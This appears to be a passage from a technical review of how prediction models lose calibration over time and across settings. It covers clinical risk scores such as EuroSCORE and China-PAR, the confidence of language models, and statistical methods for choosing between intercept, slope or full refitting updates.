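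Predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on higher-risk patients. The average age increased from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share of operations that were coronary bypasses alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. EuroSCORE correctly rates older patients and more complicated operations as riskier, but it has no input for improvements in surgery and aftercare, which were also happening. Without those improvements, mortality should have risen with predicted risk, from 4.1% to about 5.6%. Actual mortality was half that, so the risk for a patient with given risk factors had roughly halved.

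The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Better surgery helps patients at every level of risk, so those with high scores were still the most likely to die.

The change in patients also hid part of the score's loss of calibration. The death rate fell by only a third, while the observed-to-expected ratio fell by half. A hospital that had corrected the score in 2001, then lowered its predictions each year in line with the national death rate, would have predicted a mortality of nearly 4% in 2011 instead of 2.8%. To find the right correction, it would have needed to compare each year's deaths with the score's predictions for that year's patients.

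Hospitals also use EuroSCORE to judge the quality of their surgery, and an outdated score makes almost every hospital look good. When the national ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.37, a surgical unit with twice the national death rate for similar patients has a ratio of 0.74, which still looks better than expected. But a score that changed every month would also be a poor measure, because a unit could improve without its ratio falling. Jenkins and colleagues accept that continual updating may be unsuitable for comparing hospitals.

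In *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) built a replacement for the old logistic score, using data from 22,381 patients who had heart surgery during 12 weeks of 2010 in 154 hospitals across 43 countries. The old score predicted that 7.57% of them would die, but 3.9% did. The new score was well calibrated on 5,553 patients whom the researchers had set aside for testing. It predicted that 3.95% would die, and 4.18% did. But these patients were a random sample from the same 12 weeks, so the test did not measure calibration in later years.

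The new score did worse in the Netherlands. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (Cardiothoracic Surgery Registration Committee of the Netherlands Heart Registration, 2023) checked it every three months from 2013 to 2019, on a total of 103,404 procedures. The score consistently overestimated mortality, with observed-to-expected ratios between 0.50 and 0.95. Its C-statistic was always at least 0.82. With about 3,700 operations per quarter, chance probably explains only part of the variation in the ratio.

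This isn't clear evidence that calibration expired, though. A range of ratios doesn't show whether the error grew, and EuroSCORE II may have overestimated the risk of death in Dutch hospitals from the start, since only six of the 154 hospitals that supplied its data were Dutch. The result supports local testing at least as much as continual updating.

### Whether some kinds of model last longer

EuroSCORE is a logistic regression, and other kinds of model might stay calibrated for longer. Davis and colleagues (2017) tested this with seven methods, including logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. According to Van Calster and colleagues, Davis's team used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, then tracked the predictions until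 2012.

The C-statistics stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. As in heart surgery, the outcome became rarer while the patients became less healthy. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same work, also covers models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Random forests and neural networks generally drifted less than regressions. But among the mortality models, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. The mortality models that drifted less did so because they were less affected by changes in the mix of patients. That would not necessarily protect a model when treatment improves.

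*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions that found the opposite ranking. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while the slopes of tree-based models were 0.88 to 0.93. The type of model therefore does not reliably predict how long its calibration will last.

### Four clinical AI systems after deployment

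Most studies of drift apply a model to stored records. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, instead followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months while a large healthcare organisation used them in routine care. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, and system B predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D predicted complications from scans. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study.

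| System | Slope before launch | Slope in first 6 months | Slope later | AUROC before launch | AUROC later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

In the first six months, the calibration slopes of systems A and B fell by 0.13 but their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the change in calibration. Calibration was worse in months when more of the systems' inputs, such as laboratory results, were missing or late. Changes in patient demographics had little to do with it.

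The study's design limits what can be concluded from these figures. It has one author and covers one organisation, the systems are anonymous, and access to the data is restricted. Kopanitsa presents it as a conceptual contribution rather than a definitive evaluation. Some of the early decline may come from the move from stored records to live data, a change of setting rather than drift, so the further decline after six months is better evidence that calibration expires.

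It is also unclear whether the predicted risks were too high or too low, because Kopanitsa doesn't specify which of the two kinds of intercept the paper reports. System A's later intercept was −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted it together with the slope of 0.71, a predicted risk of 5% should have been about 8%, and most patients' predicted risks were probably too low. If the slope was fixed at 1, predicted risks were too high on average.

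The systems may also have changed the outcomes. Systems A and B prompt staff to act, and if early treatment prevents sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Enough such cases would lower the slope even if the model was as accurate as ever. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but doesn't model it. The problem also makes continual updating risky, because a model updated on these outcomes would learn to assign low risk to patients who avoided sepsis only because they were treated.

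### When calibration moves but decisions do not

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives less cause for concern. The researchers trained models to predict acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals, then tested them on later patients, up to 2021. The AUROCs did not change significantly. At the community hospital, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. At the other, a heart and diabetes centre, it shifted slightly for sepsis only.

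They then measured whether the models had become less useful for decisions, using the formula

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients,

where t is the risk at which the system raises an alarm. A hospital that raises alarms at a low risk is willing to accept many false alarms for each case it catches, so the formula gives each false alarm little weight. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years for any model.

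One reason may be that the sepsis and delirium models were miscalibrated mainly at high probabilities, while their alarm thresholds were only 2% to 3%. A patient with a predicted risk of 60% triggers the alarm, and would still trigger it if the model correctly predicted 40%. Drift matters most to people who use the probability itself or whose threshold is in the range where calibration has drifted.

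The result is less reassuring for the staff who responded to the alarms. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alarm rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. That is about 53 more false alarms per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 2.67%, they are equivalent in the formula to losing about 1.5 detected cases out of a possible 17. A loss of that size could easily be statistically insignificant.

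The study was also a simulation on stored records, and several of its authors worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software company. They suspect that calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium because the labels for those outcomes came from discharge codes, which depend on coding policy, while the labels for kidney injury came from laboratory values. If so, part of the drift came from changes in record-keeping rather than changes in the patients.

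The kidney-injury models stayed calibrated for three or four years, but those at the veterans' hospitals drifted over nine years. No single update schedule would suit both, which is an argument for updating models when monitoring shows a need.

### What changes around an AI product

An AI product's users may start asking harder questions once they trust it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more overconfident as tasks became harder. On an easy version of one task, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 20 years of the truth, the models were underconfident, with 80.5% confidence and 92% accuracy. A correction fitted to a product's early questions could therefore raise confidence a year later when it should lower it.

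Correct answers also change over time. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 1,342 facts with dated histories and found that they could give outdated answers confidently. But their internal states contained a signal of whether a fact had changed since training, almost independent of the signal for uncertainty. This qualifies the earlier point about renamed software functions. A model has no information about the new names, but a separate detector might learn to flag answers that are likely to be out of date.

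The benchmark used for calibration can also expire. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the reference answers in five popular benchmarks with current facts and found that between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. A developer who fits a calibration map to such answers will mark some correct responses as wrong and lower the model's confidence too much.

Developers can also cause drift by editing the model's instructions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold to keep errors below 10%. The threshold still worked after the wording became more formal, but it failed with instructions to reason step by step. A few hundred graded examples with those instructions were enough to set a new threshold that worked, with an error rate of 6.7%.

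Frequent updates can keep up with gradual drift like EuroSCORE's, but after a sudden change the first predictions will be miscalibrated however often the model is updated. *VX-One* (2026), a study of a model for perimeter security, found that calibration maps fitted on earlier periods worked on a later day with similar conditions, but none worked on a day with very different conditions. Retraining on recent data improved the model's ranking on that day but not its calibration.

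### Replacing the model

AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas a hospital may use the same risk score for a decade. A new model may differ from the old one in how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, accounts for guessing by rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and letting a model decline to answer without penalty.

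Guessing affects what a calibration map has to correct, although a model that guesses often can still be well calibrated if it gives each guess a suitably low confidence. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. If the first guesses wrongly on 10% of the other 400, it gives 40 wrong answers, and 94% of its answers are right. If the second guesses wrongly on 60% of them, it gives 240 wrong answers, and 71% are right. A map fitted to the first model would probably leave the second badly overconfident.

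Direct evidence on calibration across model versions is scarce. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for benchmark reports to include calibration metrics as standard, which would make it easier to compare versions.

The closest test is a small study, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026), which compared 33 versions of Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, such as categories for a customer's complaint. On questions with 12 options, the main released version was so overconfident that its logits had to be divided by 4.2. For 30 of the 33 versions, the right divisor was between 0.8 and 1.25. In one example, dividing by 4.2 reduced a confidence of 95% to 54%, so doing the same to most of the other versions would have ruined their calibration. Khan and Misri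 advise fitting a new correction for every version. Their questions were synthetic, and 30 of the versions came from one training recipe, so the study shows that corrections can differ greatly but not how often they do.

Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated either. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 models were worse calibrated than the original Gemma family. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 200 multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367, where lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.188. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it, but it is also a smaller, cheaper type of model, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

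*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence did not usefully predict whether the answer was right. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a confidence score mainly indicated which model had answered.

Recalibration can't always repair the damage done by a new model version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three AI judges. The new Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, which a simple correction can largely fix. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different justification for each. The study concerns quality scores rather than confidence, but the same problem would arise with confidence, because a calibration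 map gives equal scores equal probabilities and so can't recover the differences between them. The new Mistral judge could still tell good code from bad, so a test on code would have missed the failure.

A model replacement, unlike most other kinds of drift, has a known date if the supplier announces it. Before switching, a company can grade the new model's answers to a set of recent user questions. It should also stop using the old model's graded answers for calibration. Otherwise, a continual updating system that gradually reduces the weight of old outcomes would correct the new model for the old model's mistakes during the first weeks.

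## Whether the average, the spread or the ranking changes

The four views disagree first about what goes wrong when a model moves to a new setting. Researchers who would reset the average expect little to change except the overall rate of heart attacks or correct answers. Those who want a test in every setting think anything may have changed. Advocates of continual updating can point to EuroSCORE, whose average drifted while its ranking held, and to hospital AI systems whose calibration slopes fell within months. Researchers who train models to produce better confidence estimates hope to improve the ranking.

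Suppose a system gives equal numbers of answers at 60%, 75% and 90% confidence, and all three figures were accurate on the benchmark. The table shows how often answers at each level might be right in deployment.

| Confidence | Right if the average changed | Right if the spread changed | Right if the ranking changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 55% | 70% |
| 75% | 60% | 63% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% | 65% |

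If the average changed, the odds of being right have halved at every confidence level, and subtracting 0.69 from each logit restores calibration. If the spread changed, multiplying each logit by 0.5 restores it. If the ranking changed, the answers with the lowest confidence are right most often, and shifting the logits or multiplying them by a positive number can't correct that. The best map that doesn't reverse the order gives 60% to the two groups with the lowest confidence and 65% to the third.

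### Why recalibration cannot repair a ranking

The proof takes two lines. Let g be a strictly increasing calibration map:

If s₁ > s₂, then g(s₁) > g(s₂), so every pair of answers keeps its order.

The AUROC is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so it stays the same.

(Tied pairs count as half, and they stay tied.) Afrin and Shihab prove this for any population, so it holds in the target as well as the source. The recalibration formula is strictly increasing whenever its slope is positive.

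The result matters to a company that can check only half of its system's answers. It will check the half with the lowest confidence, and recalibration doesn't change which answers those are, so the company will catch the same mistakes. Recalibration can help the company estimate how many mistakes remain in the other half.

A map that is not strictly increasing can change the AUROC, usually for the worse. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on one domain and used it on another, the average AUROC fell from 0.611 to 0.588 because of the near-zero slopes mentioned earlier. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, which helps only if the system ranks wrong answers above right ones.

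### Three heart scores in the Kailuan study

*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tests China-PAR and two American scores, the pooled cohort equations (PCE) of 2013 and the PREVENT equations of 2023. It reports the average, the spread and the ranking separately, and compares correcting only the average with correcting both the average and the spread. The study included 79,497 people aged 40 to 79, of whom 4,425 had an event within ten years.

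The researchers fitted the corrections on a random 60% of the people and tested them on the other 40%. The simpler correction replaced the baseline survival and the average risk factors, or the intercept in the case of PREVENT. The fuller one also multiplied all the coefficients by a fitted slope. To measure the remaining error, the researchers drew a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk and took the average distance between the two risks. This measure is similar to the ECE but needs no bins.

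| Score | Observed-to-expected ratio, original | Slope, original | Average error, original | Average error, baseline reset | Average error, slope adjusted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE, men | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.6 points | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| PCE, women | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| China-PAR, men | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| China-PAR, women | 0.52 | 0.96 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PREVENT, men | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
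| PREVENT, women | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The paper defines the ratio as predicted over observed, but its figures make sense only as observed over predicted. For example, it gives 0.65 for the PCE in men and says that this score overestimated their risk. The original figures come from the whole cohort and the others from the 40% test group, so small differences between them mean little.

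For the PCE in men, resetting the baseline brought the observed-to-expected ratio to 0.98 but left the slope at 0.66. A man predicted to have four times the average hazard actually had about two and a half times the average. The average prediction was nearly right, but predictions were too high for high-risk men and too low for low-risk men. Adjusting the slope as well gave a ratio of 1.00 and a slope of 1.01, and reduced the average error from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

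China-PAR in women had the worst average of the six, with about half as many events as predicted, yet it needed only a baseline reset. The PCE in women had a much better average, but resetting the baseline did not reduce its average error. The size of the error in the average therefore doesn't show whether the spread is right, which only the slope can show.

The country where a score was developed didn't reliably indicate its slope either. China-PAR comes from Chinese cohorts and PREVENT from the United States, but their slopes in men were almost identical. Correcting the slope barely reduced PREVENT's average error in men, and for the worst-predicted tenth of men the error grew from at least 0.9 points to at least 1.4, presumably because the curve bends in a way that a single slope can't correct.

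All three scores ranked people about equally well, with C-indexes of 0.675 to 0.685 in men and 0.735 to 0.738 in women. Each score had the same C-index under both corrections, as the proof implies. Adding a blood marker for insulin resistance and one for inflammation did not significantly improve the C-index.

The Brier scores are puzzling. They can be split into two parts:

Brier = average of (p − f)² + average of f(1 − f),

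where f is the true frequency of events among people with predicted risk p. A strictly increasing map changes p but keeps the same people together, so only the first part can change. For the PCE in men, the better slope should have lowered the Brier score very slightly, probably by less than 0.001. Instead it rose from 0.053 to 0.055. Calibration can hardly explain that, so the cause may lie in the calculation, such as how the researchers treated people who died of other causes. But even without this problem, the Brier score would have been nearly useless for deciding whether to adjust the slope, because events were so rare.

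For decisions about statins, correcting the scores helped most where the average predicted risk had been furthest from the observed rate. Correction raised the net benefit of PCE in men and of China-PAR in women, but made no significant difference for PREVENT in either sex.

### Diabetes scores with a new outcome

The Kailuan researchers used the scores for roughly their original purpose. Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) changed the outcome as well as the population in *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*. They used five diabetes scores to predict dysglycaemia, which includes both prediabetes and diabetes, in 1,607 Ghanaians living in Ghana or abroad, 515 Black South Africans in Soweto and 3,044 people in northern Sweden.

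The African Diabetes Risk Model's average, spread and ranking were all poor. It predicted only 4% to 9% as many cases as occurred, though some underestimation was inevitable because prediabetes is more common than diabetes. The slopes were between 0.23 and 0.62, so the predictions were far too extreme. The ranking was weak, with C-statistics of only 0.59 to 0.67. When the researchers used the same scores to predict diabetes alone in the same three cohorts, every C-statistic was above 0.7, so changing the outcome had weakened the ranking. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues suggest that people who develop diabetes already differ more from healthy people at the start than people who develop only prediabetes do.

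The African model came from Tanzania, Senegal and Guinea, but it ranked the Ghanaians and South Africans about as well as the scores from Europe and the United States did. As in Kailuan, where a score came from was a poor predictor of how well it would work.

The researchers then fitted a new intercept and slope for each score in each cohort. The average error fell to 2.3 points or less among the Ghanaians and Swedes and to 3.4 or less in Soweto. Like Brindle and colleagues, the researchers apparently fitted and checked these corrections on the same people. Only the remaining error along the curve is therefore informative, and it may be slightly understated.

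The corrected scores were well calibrated but not very useful. In the Soweto cohort, 35% of people developed dysglycaemia, and the scores were better than treating everyone only if doctors set the treatment threshold at about 30% or higher. Correcting a weak score shrinks its predictions towards the average, so nearly everyone ended up with a predicted risk not far from 35%. A threshold of 20% would then select almost the whole cohort. A company would have the same problem if its AI system's confidence ranked answers poorly. After recalibration, most answers would have similar confidence, so a threshold would accept nearly all of them or nearly none.

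### How well AI confidence ranks answers on different tasks

The AI judges in Afrin and Shihab's audit also ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61. The AUROC changed by an average of 0.117 between one domain and another, and by more than 0.25 in a tenth of cases.

Much of this change may be noise. With 40 answers per domain, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.09. Two domains with the same true AUROC would differ by about 0.10 on average by chance alone. Random and real differences add as squares, so the real change was perhaps around 0.06. The audit clearly shows that these judges were bad at ranking, but it is weak evidence that how well they ranked varied much from task to task.

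The low average is not typical of current models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.90 for six models that give a probability for their chosen option, on about 1,270 questions. Two of the models, Solar Decide and Kev 4B, ranked answers about equally well (AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.78) but differed in calibration. When Solar Decide gave an answer at least 90% confidence, it was wrong 10.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Kev 4B, which gave such high confidence much less often.

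Because those questions all come from one field, they can't show whether the ranking holds elsewhere. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared six groups of subjects by asking 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU and having them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The average AUROC was highest for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750), and lowest for formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Difficulty doesn't explain the order, since the models made the most mistakes in the applied subjects.

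A gap of 0.10 is moderate, but it is an average over 33 models, and individual models may vary more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. This difference isn't visible in its overall AUROC of 0.712. However, it was the most extreme of the 33 models, and its run was incomplete. Most models made only about 20 mistakes per group of subjects, so the typical confidence interval was 0.20 wide. When Cacioli split each model's questions randomly in half, the pattern across subjects in one half hardly predicted the pattern in the other. The atlas therefore supports a general difference between subjects, but a developer can't use it to find where a particular model's confidence is unreliable.

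The ranking can also depend on how the developer asks for confidence. Twenty of the models had taken another test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. There was no correlation between how well those choices separated right answers from wrong ones and the AUROC of the models' stated confidence on MMLU. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so the format may not be the only reason.

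Moran and Whiting (2026) offer one explanation for why a ranking might fail on a new task. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, they asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. Confidence matched performance mainly on questions that were trivial or impossible for all the models. When the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship collapsed. A model's confidence seems to reflect roughly what is hard for language models in general, but little about its own particular strengths.

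If that is right, AUROC will be high on a benchmark with many trivial and impossible questions and much lower for users who ask mostly questions of middling difficulty, even if nothing about any single question changes. But yes-or-no answers are a crude measure of confidence, and letting the model state 60% or 75% might reveal more about the questions of middling difficulty.

### Overconfident on hard tasks, underconfident on easy ones

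A system that ranks answers well within each task can still rank them badly between tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that overconfidence grows with difficulty. Psychologists have long known that people show the same pattern.

The researchers built one test, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official American life tables. Between the one-year and 20-year margins, average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, much less than the true probability, which rose from 9.6% to 92%.

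A correction fitted on the easiest questions would make calibration worse on the hardest ones. Raising 80.5% to 92% means adding about 1.0 to the logit, and the same addition raises 34% to 59%, when the true rate is about 10%. If the developer fits the correction on both kinds of question, an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 2.3 match both averages. On LifeEval, the ranking is sound but the spread is too narrow. The heart and diabetes scores had predictions that were too extreme, so a developer can't assume in advance that the slope should be below 1.

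The difference between tasks is harder to correct. The next table compares logic puzzles from an American law-school admission test with reading questions from a college admission test.

| Model | Confidence on logic | Right on logic | Confidence on reading | Right on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 67% | 29% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
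| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 93% | 99% |

GPT-4o's confidence averaged 86% on the puzzles, where about 36% of its answers were right, and 79% on the reading questions, where 93% were right. A map fitted on the puzzles would lower 86% to about 36%, and any increasing map that does this must put 79% below 36%, which is far too low for the reading questions. A map fitted on the reading questions would raise 79% to 93% and would have to put the puzzles even higher. Individual confidences vary around these averages, but if most answers lie near them, no map that uses only the confidence can do well on both tasks.

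An increasing map could in theory correct Claude Sonnet 4's confidence, but it would need a slope of about 7 and would turn 60% into 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence hardly needs correcting. The sample is small (86 puzzles and 173 reading questions), but a gap like GPT-4o's is far too large to be due to chance.

The pattern was weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models had probably memorized the life tables, but the pattern of overconfidence on hard questions remained in responses without signs of memorization.

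Newer results don't all fit the pattern of overconfidence on hard questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that a model can't know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on these, because they stated 25% confidence and guessed right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question tested, so raising all its confidence scores might improve its calibration on every type. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two types and slightly underconfident on the unanswerable ones. Whether one adjustment can work for several tasks therefore depends on the model.

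### Comparing heart scores with AI confidence

These AUROCs alone don't establish that heart scores keep their ranking in new populations and AI confidence doesn't, because those of heart scores also vary a great deal, from 0.60 to 0.80 in the comparison of 16 studies described earlier. In the review by Damen and colleagues, the C-statistic tended to be higher where people's ages and cholesterol levels varied more. A score that relies heavily on age ranks a group aged 40 to 80 better than a group aged 60 to 65, even if it is equally valid for both. The AUROC of AI confidence may vary for a similar reason, if Moran and Whiting are right about trivial and impossible questions.

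A better test is whether a model built on local data would rank the same cases much better. For heart risk scores, it mostly would not. Damen and colleagues found that even re-estimating a score's coefficients on local data improved the C-statistic only slightly, so the original ranking was already close to the best those risk factors allow.

AI confidence often leaves more room for improvement. On three of their six benchmarks, Moran and Whiting found that a simple logistic regression on features of a model's written reasoning predicted success at least as well as the model's own yes-or-no judgment. CoCal, the companion network described earlier, ranked answers to factual questions much better than the model's stated confidence did. In both cases, the model's stated confidence didn't reflect available information about which answers were right. One plausible reason for the contrast is that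 age and blood pressure raise the risk of heart disease almost everywhere, while what makes a model confident about trivia won't necessarily make it right about logic.

Heart risk scores also misrank people from different populations. Because China-PAR's errors in Kailuan and Yinzhou ran in opposite directions, a Yinzhou woman with a predicted risk of 4% was probably in more danger than a Kailuan woman with a predicted risk of 10%. This rarely matters in practice, because a doctor in Kailuan sees only patients from Kailuan and can correct the average for all of them. A chatbot, however, may receive a logic puzzle and a reading question within the same minute. If its average confidence is off by different amounts on the two types of task, it can misrank its answers. A developer could fit a separate intercept for each type if the software can recognize the type.

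The evidence on AI is still thin, but better data would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers would need to ask one system for its confidence in the same way throughout and grade its answers on many different tasks, including real users' requests. With about 200 wrong answers per task instead of 20, Cacioli's typical interval would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.06, narrow enough to tell a real change in ranking from noise. Fitting an intercept and a slope for each task would show which varies. If the slopes clustered around one value and only the intercepts moved, the epidemiologists' simple correction would suit AI as well. Researchers would also need to give several systems the same questions, because a drop in AUROC that all of them share probably comes from the questions, while a drop in only one suggests a problem with that system's confidence. Cacioli proposes repeating the comparison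 of subjects on a benchmark with entirely different questions, such as GPQA.

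## How much to update: intercept, slope or the whole model

Even if the average, the spread and the ranking have all changed, correcting all three may not be worthwhile. Every estimate has some chance error, and a small sample of graded answers is enough to estimate only a few numbers reliably. Epidemiologists usually choose among four options.

| Update | Numbers estimated | What it can correct |
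|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Intercept | 1 | The average |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | The average and the spread |
| Refitting | All of them (15 in the lung-transplant model below) | The average, the spread and the ranking |

Temperature scaling, the usual choice in machine learning, also estimates one number, but that number is the slope.

An update that estimates too few numbers leaves an error, called bias, that more data can't remove. In *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon (2023) tested a model of IVF success on 91,035 British women. Only 1% more women had a baby than predicted, so a new intercept had almost nothing to correct. But the slope was 0.74, which means the predictions were too extreme. Only updates that also changed the slope or the individual coefficients improved calibration. Missing data may explain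 part of the low slope, because the researchers had to fill in two predictors for nearly all the women.

An update that estimates too many parameters fits noise in the sample and predicts new cases less well. The review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* recommends simple updates when the old and new data differ little and more extensive ones when they differ a lot. How extensive the update should be depends just as much on the number of outcomes.

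### How many outcomes each number needs

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For an intercept fitted with the slope held at 1, it is about

SE(a) ≈ 1/√(n·p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of outcomes and p is the probability of the outcome. In logistic regression, each case contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the intercept. At 50% accuracy that is 0.25, so 16 graded answers contribute 4 units and the standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5 logits. Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts this into a probability error of about 12.5 percentage points.

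| Graded answers | Standard error in logits | Standard error in probability | 95% range when true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 12.5 points | 27–73% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 points | 40–60% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 2.5 points | 45–55% |

Re-estimating the intercept helps on average only if the right intercept has moved by more than the standard error of the new estimate, SE(a). If it has moved by d logits, keeping the old intercept gives a squared error of d², while re-estimating it gives an average squared error of SE(a)². With 16 answers, accuracy has to move about 12 points from 50% before re-estimating is better on average.

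A language model's confidence is often off by more than that, so small samples can still be useful. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, 50 graded examples were enough to improve calibration substantially.

Rare outcomes need larger samples. When p is small, n·p(1 − p) is close to the number of events, so the standard error is about one divided by the square root of that number. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 logits takes 100 cases when the outcome rate is 50%, about 530 when it is 5% and about 2,500 when it is 1%. The same applies when wrong answers are rare, so a developer whose system is right 95% of the time also needs about 530 graded answers. At a risk of 5%, an error of 0.2 logits is only about one percentage point, but that is still a fifth of the risk.

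These formulas fail in very small samples. If a system is right 95% of the time, a sample of 16 answers has a 44% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case the best-fitting intercept is infinite.

For a slope fitted together with an intercept, the matching formula is

SE(b) ≈ 1/(s·√(n·p(1 − p))),

where s is the standard deviation of the original logits, with each case weighted by its p(1 − p). A slope is hard to estimate when all the confidences are similar, because it describes how accuracy changes as confidence changes.

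Suppose a calibrated system gives half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 60%. With 100 graded answers, the slope's standard error is 0.28, so the fitted slope will usually fall between 0.45 and 1.55, although the correct slope is 1. With 400 answers, the range narrows to 0.73 to 1.27. Temperature scaling has a smaller standard error, 0.21 with 100 answers, because it doesn't also estimate an intercept. This may be one reason temperature scaling beat Platt scaling when Afrin and Shihab fitted both on 16 graded answers.

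Estimating k parameters from n answers with accuracy p adds roughly k·p(1 − p)/n to the Brier score on new cases. With 100 answers at 50% accuracy, estimating one parameter adds 0.0025 and estimating 15 adds 0.0375.

### Closed testing

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a series of statistical tests for choosing between the four options. A researcher with outcomes from the new setting follows these steps:

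1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
2. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original and stop.
3. Compare the refitted model with the original plus a new intercept. If it doesn't fit significantly better, update only the intercept and stop.
4. Compare the refitted model with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If it doesn't fit significantly better, update those two numbers. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

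Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The researcher doubles the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters the refitted model estimates. For a model with m coefficients and an intercept, that number is m + 1 in step 2, m in step 3 and m − 1 in step 4.

The order of the tests keeps false alarms rare. Running several separate tests of the original model would make an unnecessary update more likely by chance, so the researcher changes nothing unless the test in step 2 is significant. In simulations where no update was needed, the procedure led to one 5% to 8% of the time, with the higher rates in small samples.

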